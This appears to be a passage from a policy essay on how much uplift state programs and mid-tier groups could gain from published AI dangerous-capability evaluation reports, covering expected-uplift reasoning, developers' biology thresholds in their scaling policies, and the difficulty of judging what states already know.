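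That exception makes any missing knowledge more valuable. A state can usually provide the buildings, equipment and time whose lack would stop a smaller group, so a single gap in its knowledge may be all that prevents it from succeeding. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that a state lacks a certain finding, and that learning it would raise the state's chance of success by 30 percentage points. A mid-tier group has a 75% chance of lacking the same finding but would gain only two points from it. If both would read and understand the report, the average uplift is 1.5 points for each. A state is likely to do more damage if it succeeds, so a small chance that it lacks a finding can matter as much as a large chance that a weaker group lacks it.

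### What a state could learn about its rivals

Even a state with nothing to learn about biology may want to know what its rivals' models can do. Evaluation reports are an unusually good source of this information because developers test models before release, sometimes with the safeguards off. A foreign government can't repeat those tests unless it has stolen the model. OpenAI's invited experts found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at thinking of novel threats, and even that brief published verdict is useful to a government trying to judge how far ahead an American company is.

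Such results are better evidence of what a model can do than of what it can't. In a cybersecurity example given by Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of examples of a common type of software flaw in one test. When another project gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A state that relied on the first result would have badly underestimated the model, but it could have learned from the second that work on the supporting software was worth funding.

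Knowing which work is more likely to succeed can raise a program's chance of success, even without instructions. Suppose a state can fund only one of two lines of work, one with a 60% chance of success and the other with 40%, and it can't tell which is which. Choosing at random gives it a 50% chance on average. A report that settled the question would raise that to 60%. If the state could settle it with a week of its own testing, the report would save it only that week. But if the answer depends on a model it can't access, the report may be its only source. December's joint statement on cryptography provided something similar. It gave no method but indicated that strong models could find weaknesses worth looking for.

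Other gains affect decisions more than abilities. A government that learns how far a rival has got might start a weapons program, as Japan did after Western powers renounced biological weapons, or strengthen its defenses. A reassuring result could also calm it. These reactions change the number of attempts but not *U*.

A state would probably gain only modestly from any one report. Its intelligence service has other sources, and it would take into account that developers have reason to advertise what their models can do and some reason to play down the danger. For a strong state, this gain is still more plausible than a technical one. Redaction does little to prevent it, because the useful part is the main finding, which the public also needs to judge whether a model is safe.

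### The actors that developers plan for

Developers' safety policies show which actors the companies think could gain from AI models. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July distinguishes people by what they can already do. OpenAI's two levels for biology are simpler.

| Threshold | Whom the model might help | What the model would provide |
|---|---|---|
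| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Individuals or groups with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significant help in making or obtaining a potentially catastrophic weapon and using it |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | A substitute for a world-leading specialist it would otherwise have to recruit |
| Anthropic, automated research | Any user, including those with the backing of leading states | The work of large, top-tier research teams |
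| OpenAI, High | Novices | Meaningful help in creating known threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, among others | Help in developing a highly dangerous new threat |

Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team is a program with millions of dollars and help from people who recently earned doctorates at leading universities. Anthropic estimates that there are hundreds of world-leading specialists, and it is concerned with weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Aum came fairly close to the example, since it had millions of dollars and a program head who had done doctoral work, though in the wrong specialty. The threshold in effect describes a group like Aum that is better run but lacks a world-leading specialist.

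Anthropic has changed how it describes these actors. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs", according to its list of revisions (Anthropic, 2026). A later version referred to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* from ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. In May 2026 the test became whether a model could replace the missing specialist. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it shifts the emphasis from how strong the actor is to what the actor lacks, which is a better guide to uplift.

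Leading states now appear by name only in connection with automated research. Anthropic recommends that once AI can do the work of top research teams, developers should show that even users backed by such a state would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Weapons development is among the fields it lists. But its current tests for this threshold cover only research on AI, so they don't measure how much a model would help a state's weapons scientists.

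Results in recent system cards suggest that models could already help experts with some kinds of work. A trained virologist could plausibly get useful advice from a model with GPT-6 Astra's virology score, particularly outside their own specialty. The experts' assessment of GPT-6.2 suggests less benefit for someone who wants a new idea. OpenAI's 2024 trial was too small to settle whether experts gain more from a model than students do.

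All this counts against the strict version of premise 5, that everyone able to use hazardous knowledge already has it. Anthropic's policy assumes that some trained teams lack expertise a model could supply, which is why it has a threshold for teams without a specialist. But a report can't replace a specialist as a model can, so a team that lacks expertise can still gain nothing from published scores.

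The policies also use a different baseline. Anthropic compares a team that has the new model with one that has only the best models of 2023. By that standard, a new model can cross the threshold even if competing models already offer the same help. The baseline for a report's uplift includes today's models, so Anthropic's thresholds can't be used to estimate it.

### A baseline that outsiders can't see

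Barnett and Thiergart argue that outsiders can hardly assess a state attacker's maximum capability, because the information is classified and public evidence supports only limited inferences. They raise this as a problem for evaluators, who need to be better than attackers at finding out what a model can do. It is also a problem for anyone who claims to know what a state would gain from a report, since *q* depends on what the state has already discovered.

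Public-key cryptography shows how wrong outsiders can be about what a state knows. When American researchers published the idea in 1976, Britain's GCHQ already had Cocks's method, which it kept secret until 1997. An observer at the time could reasonably have supposed that the idea was new to the British government. A skeptic who doubted this would have been right, but nobody outside could have known it. The same secrecy would hide a state that knew much less than outsiders assumed.

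Someone deciding what to publish can partly avoid this problem by considering what the report contains instead of what its readers already know. A report with no technical detail that could help with an attack gives no technical uplift to any state, whatever that state already knows. If the report does contain such detail, the belief that states must already know it is a guess and a poor reason to publish it.

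No study measures what mid-tier groups or state programs gain from evaluation reports. The uplift trials tested models rather than reports about them, and the readers in *ReproBAIT* were AI agents. Mid-tier groups are easier to study than state programs because researchers can recruit people with similar training. Researchers could give trained volunteers a harmless stand-in project, let half of them read a report about AI performance on similar work, and compare the results. A government could run the same experiment with its own weapons experts but would probably classify the results.
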